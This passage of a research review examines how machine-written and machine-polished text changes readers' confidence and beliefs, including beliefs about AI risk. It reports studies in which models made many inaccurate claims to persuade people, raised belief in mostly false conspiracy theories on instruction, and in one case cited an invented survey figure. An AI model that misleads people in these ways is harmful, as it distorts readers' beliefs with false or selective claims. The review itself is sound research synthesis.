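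Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave about 200 people either the original article or the final version. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan. That group noticed that the text was less informative, and the two groups did not detectably differ in their support for the renovation.

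The finding about credibility comes from different texts. The researchers wrote ten short passages about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The passages started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps nearly all had converged on about 4.4. The chain made tentative passages more assertive and overstated ones more careful, so the library article doesn't show that repeated rewriting always makes a text sound more certain.

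Readers found the final versions more credible. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a heavily hedged passage and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a very assertive one. Readers also thought the final versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence, but were no more willing to use sweeteners.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that rewriting can make a text seem more authoritative while removing what readers need to judge it. Both effects appear in their data, but in different texts, and they did not test whether the library article seemed more credible after losing its facts. The sweetener passages were also deliberately strange. Readers have good reason to distrust a passage that calls a claim about diet a mathematical fact, and to trust it more once the chain has toned it down. The hedged passage is more worrying because readers trusted it more after it had become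 more certain without any new evidence, though the original may have been more cautious than the evidence required.

### Readability and confidence

Unlike these studies, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had something close to a right answer against which to check people's confidence. Its 297 participants, who had a background in computer science, edited abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. Some received the original abstracts of published papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their edited version.

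Among participants who did not know where their abstract came from, those with an AI abstract rated it more readable (73.0 against 67.9 out of 100), changed about 65 fewer characters, and were 2.34 points more confident about their edited versions. When Hazra and colleagues adjusted for readability, the confidence gap fell to 1.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that readability explains most of the extra confidence.

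That seems too strong. The gap fell by slightly less than half, and when the analysis also adjusted for gender and education, it was 2.24 points, almost as large as at the start. The same people rated both readability and their own confidence, so liking an abstract in general could have raised both ratings. Participants who knew that AI had written their abstract rated it slightly less readable, though chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, readability ratings partly reflect what people think of the source.

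The reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants with AI abstracts were therefore more confident but no more successful, which suggests that the smooth text made them overconfident. However, they were confident that reviewers would accept the abstracts, not that the claims in them were true.

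Participants with doctorates went against the overall pattern and edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones. Experience may have taught them to look past smooth writing, in which case expert readers of AI forecasts might also be harder to impress. But they may have edited more only because they disliked the style.

It is also unclear what makes machine-written prose feel readable. In Huber and Niklaus's tests, the larger models used longer words and merged sentences, and their rewrites scored worse on standard formulas for reading ease. But the people in the other studies found AI text clearer or more readable. Text may feel clear more because it is well organised than because its words are simple, though the studies used different texts and models, so this is only tentative evidence.

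### Stronger opinions or more neutral ones

Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues found almost the reverse in a trial with 100 Americans, who wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?". The researchers randomly allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it little or not at all for the writing itself, and 27 let it write a large part of the essay. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among these heavy users than among people without a model. (If 30% of the essays written without a model were neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.)

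The tasks, and the ways of judging the results, were very different:

| Test | What the model received | Could the content change? | Who or what judged the result | Main change in opinion or certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, rating or bullet points | The writer's position, sometimes with reasons | Yes, a great deal | Human readers | More extreme |
| Röttger and colleagues, full paragraph | The writer's complete text | Yes, but less | Human readers | Smaller changes in impressions overall |
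| Abdulhai and colleagues, essay trial | Whatever the participant typed | Yes, completely | GPT-4o | More neutral |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, self-driving cars | A full draft, usually with expert comments | Yes | Software, and the researchers' own reading | Often more favourable to the cars |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, sweeteners | The previous version in the chain | Yes | A score for assertiveness | Towards moderate certainty |

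The most important difference is probably how much of the writer's opinion the model was given. Röttger and colleagues' participants settled on a position first, and the model received it. In the essay trial, people could give the model just the question, without a position to argue. Both results would follow if a model gives a balanced answer to an open question but argues firmly for a side when given one. The effect on extremity was strongest when the model had only bullet points, which fits this explanation. The bullet points gave it the writer's position and reasons, but no sentences to show how strongly the writer felt.

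The comparison in the essay trial is also weaker than it looks. The researchers randomized access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and many of their essays would have been neutral without it. Röttger and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two texts from the same person. Their three models also had similar effects, so the choice of model is less likely to explain the disagreement, although none of the three was GPT-4o mini.

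The measures also differ, since Röttger and colleagues' readers rated how extreme a writer seemed, while GPT-4o classified the essays as for, against or neutral. An essay that mentioned both sides could count as neutral even if its writer seemed very confident.

However, a model given the writer's position does not always strengthen it. One student opened an essay on self-driving cars with some excitement, comparing them to *Back to the Future* and noting that companies were already testing them. Gemini, told to expand the essay, replaced this opening with a statement that the cars present "a complex dual potential". The sweetener passages also took clear positions, and the chain moved the boldest of them towards the middle.

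For writing about AI, this suggests that much depends on what the writer asks the model to do. Someone who asks it to argue that AI will overtake human experts by 2030 may get a more confident case than they would have made themselves, and readers may change their views too much. If the writer instead asks when AI will overtake human experts, they may get a survey of opinions, even if they hold a firm and well-informed view that readers ought to hear, and readers may change their views too little.

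Very little of this evidence is about style alone. Röttger and colleagues came closest when they gave the model a full paragraph, as did Abdulhai and colleagues when they asked for grammar corrections without expert comments. Nobody measured whether readers changed their minds in either case. The paragraphs in the persuasion test came from bullet points, so differences in content may explain the whole result.

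### Texts that resemble each other

The studies agree more closely that machine rewriting makes texts more alike. Röttger and colleagues found less variety on 22 of their 29 ratings. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points. The tenth of writers who seemed least confident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points of perceived confidence from AI, while the tenth who seemed most confident gained 2.6.

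Part of that shrinkage may be a statistical illusion. Only about ten people rated each paragraph, so some paragraphs got low scores partly by bad luck, and a second paragraph by the same writer would tend to score higher even without AI. But the overall standard deviation also fell, and that measure does not depend on picking out extreme cases, so some of the effect is probably real.

In the essay trial, the researchers mapped the essays by meaning and found that heavy users' essays clustered tightly, while those written without a model were widely spread. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, although they weren't allowed to look anything up outside the chat, so their essays could seem better supported without anyone having checked the evidence. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those written without it, so the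 loss of variety seems to come from letting the model do the writing.

Variety can also disappear within a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a balanced passage with three views about how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. The chain tended to replace "some people think this and others think that" with a general framework for understanding the issue, without strongly favouring any side. Readers rated the result less fair to the different perspectives (4.85 against 5.90 on a seven-point scale).

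A similar test used a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, with two arguments on each side. The arguments that people usually find stronger survived better than the weaker ones, and readers of the final version thought it much less balanced than the original. They supported hosting the speaker about as much as readers of the original did, but were less confident in their position (4.61 against 5.31). So a smooth text that leaves out opposing arguments doesn't necessarily make people more confident, at least when they can tell that something is missing.

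Readers may find it harder to notice that differences between writers have disappeared. Suppose one forecaster has studied AI progress for years and is nearly certain of a date, while another is guessing. Readers should normally give the first forecast more weight. If polishing makes both articles sound equally sure, readers lose one of the few clues about which forecaster to trust, even if no facts change.

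## Whether facts or style make machine arguments persuasive

The polishing experiments don't show whether readers respond to the reasons in machine-written text or to its style. Researchers who study political persuasion have come closer to an answer by telling a model to argue with facts, stories or moral appeals, then measuring how far people's opinions move. If facts cause most of the change, at least some of it is probably learning, but if style does, much more of it is likely to be distortion.

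### Claims and persuasion

In a large 2025 study of UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 models and 707 political issues. For each conversation, they randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were, for example, to use stories or to present its case in terms of moral values, and one was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

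Telling the model to use facts worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the simplest instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a strong link between claims and persuasion. They estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had themselves trained for conversation. Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit the same pattern.

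This does not quite prove that facts persuade, because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also write more, sound more expert or make firmer claims. Names, dates and percentages are part of a text's style as well as its content, and a statistic can impress readers who cannot check it.

In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. But the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over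 debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

A model that writes short messages slowly still writes machine prose, so this result counts against the idea that machine style is very persuasive on its own. But elite debaters are fluent too, and the model might still have beaten a clumsy writer with the same facts. The limit also reduced words, claims and speed together, so we can't tell which gave the models their edge.

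### Messages without a conversation

People mostly encounter arguments about AI timelines in articles and posts rather than in conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test closer to this, in which participants only read a 200-word persuasive message. The effect was 6.1 points for a message by GPT-4o and 6.9 points for one by GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models had effects 2.9 and 3.6 points larger, respectively.

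If six or seven points of agreement meant six or seven points of probability, a reader who started at 20% would end at 26% or 27%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 or 1.5 would justify that shift, so a short message containing one decent piece of evidence could cause it without distorting anyone's belief. A message's total effect is also several times the 1.41-point difference that Röttger and colleagues found between AI-assisted and human paragraphs. The two studies used different texts and issues, but together they suggest that most of a persuasive paragraph's effect on opinion would occur without a model's help.

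Some of the effect lasts. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

### The cost in accuracy

Telling models to use facts made some of them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. If we round these counts to 25 and ten, people received 15 or 16 accurate claims and nine or ten inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of about eight and two.

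The pattern held for other ways of making models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. They estimate that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

The researchers think the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that chance could explain. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

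The test with Llama was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers found that replacing some true claims with false ones did not change how persuasive a conversation was, but we would expect the same result if people can't tell the two apart. Their evidence suggests that falsehoods persuade no better than truths, but falsehoods may persuade just as well. If every claim added 0.3 points regardless of its accuracy, the nine or ten inaccurate claims in the GPT-4o example would have added nearly three points of distortion.

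Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instruction as the earlier study, on some of the same issues, and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the researchers did not compare the two models directly.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out which parts of a machine argument matter by removing them. Their participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that argued against it. They then rated their confidence again. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, used GPT-4 and changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

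| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| No evidence or reasoned counterargument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference. In that version, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It relied instead on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, the model's first message included a request to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

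The model presumably wrote fluently in every version, so the experiment shows that fluent text does little without facts. It does not show that fluency adds nothing to facts. To find that out, researchers would need to give some people the same facts in clumsy prose:

| | Fluent text | Clumsy text |
|---|---|---|
| With facts | 10.9 | Not tested |
| Without facts | 3.8 | Not tested |

Fluency would hardly matter if the facts in clumsy prose had lowered belief by ten points, but it would account for more than half of the baseline effect if they had lowered it by five. It is quite plausible that fluency works this way, by helping people follow an argument when the text contains one.

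Costello and colleagues go further and argue that their results count against the idea that a large effect requires rhetorical skill, by which they mean arranging the same content more persuasively. But they did not test a version that kept the facts but removed the skill. Their experiment could also reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so it could easily have missed a style effect as small as those in the polishing experiments.

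The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims than the baseline replies (17.7 against 26.2 per conversation). At 0.3 points per claim, they should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less. The experiment's best estimate was that they reduced it by 2.7 points more, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The researchers on the two projects counted claims differently, so the 0.3 figure may not apply here. But the result fits Costello and colleagues' suggestion that having the right counterevidence matters more than having a lot of it.

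Much deeper cuts in length do seem to make the model less persuasive. The limit in Hackenburg and colleagues' debating experiment shortened the model's replies to about a sixth of their usual length and reduced its persuasive effect by around 30%. Perhaps the first few relevant facts account for most of the effect, and adding twenty more increases it only slightly.

In a second experiment with 903 people, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message from GPT-5.2. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), so facts can persuade without back-and-forth. But the message addressed each person's stated reasons, which an article for a general audience cannot do.

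### Results that point the other way

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested whether the advantage of facts holds for newer models. In two experiments with 19,145 people in total, seven models argued about the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Half the conversations used Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to concentrate on facts, and half used a plain instruction to persuade.

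The facts instruction did not make the models more persuasive on average. The persuasive effect, measured here as the change in the share of people who took the model's side, rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell from 20.4 to 11.0 for GPT-5. The older GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive, so the GPT-5 result is probably not due to chance.

Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. People's opinions did not change more in conversations where sources and numbers were more prominent. The technique most strongly associated with opinion change was urging people to do something, such as contact a representative or sign a petition. GPT-5 did this far more than the other models when given the plain instruction.

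These findings weaken the claim that more facts always mean more persuasion, but they don't show that facts are unimportant. A model with the plain instruction still gave people facts, along with moral arguments, and the instruction to concentrate on facts may have left less room for other persuasive content. The ratings also measured how prominent named sources and figures were, not the number of claims. A conversation could include many relevant facts without naming a source for any of them.

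Chen and colleagues also object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it argue worse in general, in which case some of the drop in persuasion comes from weaker arguing rather than from the lack of facts. This could apply to the fall from 10.9 to 3.8 points in the conspiracy experiment, where the instruction ruled out reasoning as well as evidence. Removing all the reasons from an argument probably makes it worse in other ways too.

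### Factual arguments for false conclusions

A model can also support a false claim with facts, or what look like facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were rated false in fact-checks.

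The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. Results were similar with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, where belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. People in the first experiment thought the model gave them more new information when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it (6.2 versus 5.1 on a ten-point scale), and that its arguments were stronger.

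So even if facts change people's minds, that alone doesn't show that people have learned something. Participants apparently responded to claims that looked like evidence, and few could check them during a conversation. The truth did have one advantage, since belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of people when the model argued against the theory, but for only 7% when it argued for it.

Costello and colleagues next told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief in conspiracies by about as much as before (11.0 points), but when it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points. The smaller increase was partly due to conversations in which the model would not defend the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without that instruction.

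False claims therefore helped the model promote conspiracies, which seems to contradict the view that falsehoods are only a by-product. The difference in subject may explain this. Inventing claims adds little to an argument about immigration or taxes, because either side can find plenty of true and relevant facts, but fewer such facts are available to someone arguing for a false theory.

Forecasts about AI are more like the political issues in this respect. A writer who thinks expert-beating AI will arrive by 2030 and a writer who thinks it won't can both find real evidence, and selecting from it may mislead readers more than making facts up. Suppose six independent facts bear on the question. Three favour arrival by 2030, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and three count against it equally strongly. A reader who starts out giving arrival by 2030 a 20% chance should still give it 20% after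 seeing all six. An article that presents only the three favourable facts could move that reader to 46% without making a false statement.

If readers know that the writer set out to argue for an early date, they should discount the article heavily, because a determined advocate can nearly always find three favourable facts. The conspiracy experiments suggest that many people do not discount advocacy enough. In the quarter of conversations where the ordinary GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, belief in the theories it promoted still rose by 11.5 points.

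Some models mislead people on instruction far more than others. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories when told to, and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude and more than 80% for the other two. Having a model argue a case therefore does not always make it less accurate, although a model that refuses to argue for false theories could still be selective about open questions.

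### Whether machine prose is easy to read

Machine prose often isn't easy to read by the standard formulas, although concern about its fluency assumes that it is. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to persuade them to give a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. People gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human partner argued for 59.9% of the time.

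Claude's text was both more persuasive and harder, according to the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the number of years of schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Claude's messages had a reading grade level of 8.2 and the human messages 3.5. Claude's sentences averaged 10.9 words and the humans' 5.4, which accounts for about 2.2 grades of the gap (0.39 × 5.5). Claude's longer words account for the rest. Neither kind of text was difficult, and most 14-year-olds could read Claude's messages. The scores compare short paragraphs with brief chat messages, since Claude wrote 70 words per question on average and the human partners wrote only 14.

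The same pattern appears in more formal writing. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers. The machine-written summaries scored as harder to read than both the researchers' summaries and the papers' abstracts on all seven formulas used. The researchers' summaries were slightly easier than the abstracts.

These formulas mostly count the lengths of words and sentences, so shuffling a paragraph's sentences would not change its score. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) took context into account in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*. They trained a program on recordings of eye movements to predict how long readers spend on each word, and applied it to 496 articles by people and to machine rewrites of them. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, and the predicted time per word was higher. But the words were easier to predict from their context, and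 the rewrites were shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article was slightly lower. No one read the articles for this comparison, and the program may be less accurate for machine prose if its training texts contained none.

The answer therefore depends on what researchers measure:

| Measure | Machine text compared with human text | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Readability formulas | Harder | Liu and colleagues; *Not too long do read*; Huber and Niklaus |
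| Predicted reading time per word | Longer | Cekini and colleagues |
| Predicted reading time per article | Slightly shorter | Cekini and colleagues |
| Predictability of words in context | Higher | Cekini and colleagues |
| Readers' own ratings | Clearer or more readable | Röttger and colleagues; Hazra and colleagues |

Of these measures, readers' ratings come closest to processing fluency. By that standard machine prose is probably fluent, though not simple. It tends to use longer words than people do, in a more predictable order, and readers find it clear. None of these studies measured both how easy a text felt and how far it changed the same readers' beliefs, so the link between the two in machine-written arguments is still a guess.

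Complex language may even make machine arguments more persuasive. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's more complex style made it seem more expert. If so, a ban on complicated language might remove some unearned authority from machine-written forecasts, but it would not make them less persuasive in the way processing fluency theory predicts.

### Confident wording

Style also includes how sure a text sounds. Liu and colleagues counted hedges, such as "maybe", and extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally", in the quiz conversations. Claude used fewer hedges and more extreme words than people did. The extreme words statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's eight-point advantage, but hedges did not help explain it.

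Two other studies offer similar evidence. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that in online debates, definitive wording was associated with slightly higher odds of persuading human readers (an odds ratio of 1.07), and links to outside evidence had a somewhat stronger association (1.16). Chen and colleagues found that opinions changed less in conversations where the model hedged or acknowledged trade-offs.

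All of this evidence is correlational, because none of the researchers varied confidence at random. A model may hedge more with people who keep raising good objections, and those people are hard to persuade anyway. Confident words alone are also not enough. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used extreme words more often than Claude but was not clearly more persuasive than people overall.

The effect of confidence may also wear off. Claude's advantage in the quiz began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterwards they followed its advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). There was no such drop for human partners. People can evidently learn to discount a fluent and confident source once they notice it is wrong, but this requires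 already knowing some of the answers, which readers of AI forecasts rarely do.

### Machines compared with people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between older models and people (0.02 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce). This suggests that machine style is not very persuasive in itself, because if it were, machine-written arguments should beat human ones even when both are short. However, the results varied a lot between studies, and there were too few studies to establish why.

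This average is dated. Seven of its 12 estimates concern single messages, the format closest to an article, and all seven come from GPT-4 or earlier models. The other five come from conversations, including Liu and colleagues' quiz. So the meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that fluent machine text has a large built-in advantage, but it can't rule out an advantage for current models.

Newer models do better, at least in conversation. On the immigration question, the four models in Chen and colleagues' first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation contained about 600 words from the model and let it answer objections. As in the contest with the debaters, the models had far more room to make their case, so their success is weak evidence about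 the effect of style.

### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Most of these experiments measure agreement with a statement, which may not predict what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

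The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed clearly from zero. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, especially since the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing (from 16.2 to 23.7 points).

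In the first experiment, the instruction to use facts increased support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it did not increase signing any more than they did. In the second experiment, it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign. The conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, but did not produce more signatures.

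Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who already had. If the same holds for petitions about AI, a machine-written appeal to pause AI development could collect many signatures without changing what people believe about the risk.

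## Studies of how arguments change beliefs about AI

Few researchers have measured how arguments change beliefs about AI, and many of their studies are small or lack a control group. Most of the studies covered beliefs about risk, and hardly any covered when people expect AI to reach a given level of capability. The results still give a rough idea of how much people's beliefs change.

### Written arguments for AI risk

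In 2024 AI Impacts, a group known for its surveys of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes its results as very confusing. In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%, a change that would be justified by evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. About 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, a difference that could be due to chance.

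One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed to show AI might threaten humanity, but only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. So their ratings of an argument were a poor guide to its content, though their estimates may have followed the content a little better. The ranking is weak evidence, however. With about 45 people per argument, the poll could reliably detect only differences of at least about 12 points between two arguments, assuming changes in estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points.

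The argument from expert opinion did worst. Its example of the probability experts assign to extinction was 5%, so a reader who started at 24% and trusted experts had good reason to lower their estimate.

When the arguments came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. People who chose from ranges gave lower initial estimates than those who used a slider. Slider users changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Some of the change in any study like this is therefore noise from asking twice.

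### A public event and a chatbot

People's beliefs changed more at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

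About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would justify that rise. Newcomers moved most:

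| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Learning may explain some of this pattern, since people who don't know the arguments have more to learn from them, but it doesn't explain all of it. Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship with their estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates. If they had only caught up with what the others knew, we would expect the two groups to give similar estimates. The newcomers may have raised their estimates too far, or the experts may have known counterarguments that an hour's discussion did not cover. Both explanations are guesses, because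 one group had only 15 people and another had ten.

Kestin and Soares treat a rise in confidence, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, as a further sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But smooth text can also make people more confident, as it seems to have done for the participants who edited machine-written abstracts. There was also no control group. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 29 people moved up and only six moved down, but some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. People who choose to attend such a talk and already put the risk at about 50% are also very different from the public.

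In 2025, campaigners built a chatbot to do something similar automatically. It asks people why they doubt that AI could kill everyone, answers their objections, and invites them to rate how much it changed their minds. These ratings are weak evidence of persuasion because users choose whether to leave one, and at least one person who gave a zero was convinced before using the chatbot. A critic found that the chatbot had supported its case with an invented survey figure and links that didn't work. Its builders replied that it rarely discussed surveys and mostly made valid arguments.

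Other critics asked whether the same method could persuade people of something false. The builders thought its success depended on being right, but they kept its instructions private in case someone adapted them to argue for any position. The conspiracy experiments suggest the critics' concern was justified, since GPT-4o raised belief in mostly false theories about as much as it lowered belief in them.

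### Experiments with control groups

The largest experiments on this subject used machine-written text. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing.

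The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more likely to cause, or be capable of causing, a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about six or seven points out of 100. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase in the third experiment was equivalent to only about three points out of 100 and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. As in the AI Impacts polls, the result depended partly on how people gave their answers.

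Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any differences between groups would come from content. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means we know only roughly how much machine-written headlines about AI risk affect people compared with no headlines, and not whether the original headlines would have affected them less.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found larger shifts in beliefs about AI's effect on the environment. They gave each of 2,142 Americans a positive paragraph, a negative paragraph or nothing, then asked them to rate that effect from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those given nothing averaged 8.5. The positive paragraph raised ratings by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered them by 29.4, or about 10 and 15 points on a 0–100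 scale.

The positive paragraph gave estimates of how far AI could cut energy use in American buildings, while the negative one stated that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Neither mentioned the other's subject. The positive paragraph was also easy to misread. Its estimate was that AI would save about 8% of energy by 2050 if other things continued as usual, but it then gave a figure of up to 90% for the cut in carbon emissions when AI is combined with new policies and low-carbon power. A reader who credited AI with the whole 90% would overestimate its benefits, even though no sentence in the paragraph was false.

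When Brodeur and colleagues asked participants what the paragraph said about AI's impact, the answers averaged more than 70 points in the expected direction. Participants' own ratings moved at most a little over a third of that distance. Although both paragraphs changed readers' views, those readers felt slightly less informed about the subject than the control group did.

This experiment varied one aspect of presentation while holding the facts fixed. Half the paragraphs attributed their claims to a scientist and half to a news article. The attribution made almost no difference (20.4 points against 20.7 for the positive paragraph), but the name of a source is only a small part of how a text reads.

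Language models can also change people's views on AI policy without being told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, while a control group talked to the same models about travel. Half of the twelve topics concerned rules for AI chatbots, such as which sources they should cite and whether they should be inoffensive by default. On those topics, people's answers changed by an average of 1.3 points on a 0–10 scale. This average counts changes in both directions, including random ones, so the net effect on opinion was probably much smaller.

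Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary people read balanced material, discuss it in groups and question competing experts. The conversations tended to move opinion in the same directions as deliberation had, but the travel conversations did not. The comparison is a clever way to approximate the warranted shift when nobody knows the right answer. It works less well for a subject that changes as fast as AI, since the polls on chatbots date from 2023. It also checks the pattern of changes across questions more than whether any one change was too large.

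Participants in the experiment found some models much more compelling and enjoyable than others, and rated GPT-5 poorly, but the models changed opinions by similar amounts. This is weak evidence that a pleasant style does not have a large effect on belief.

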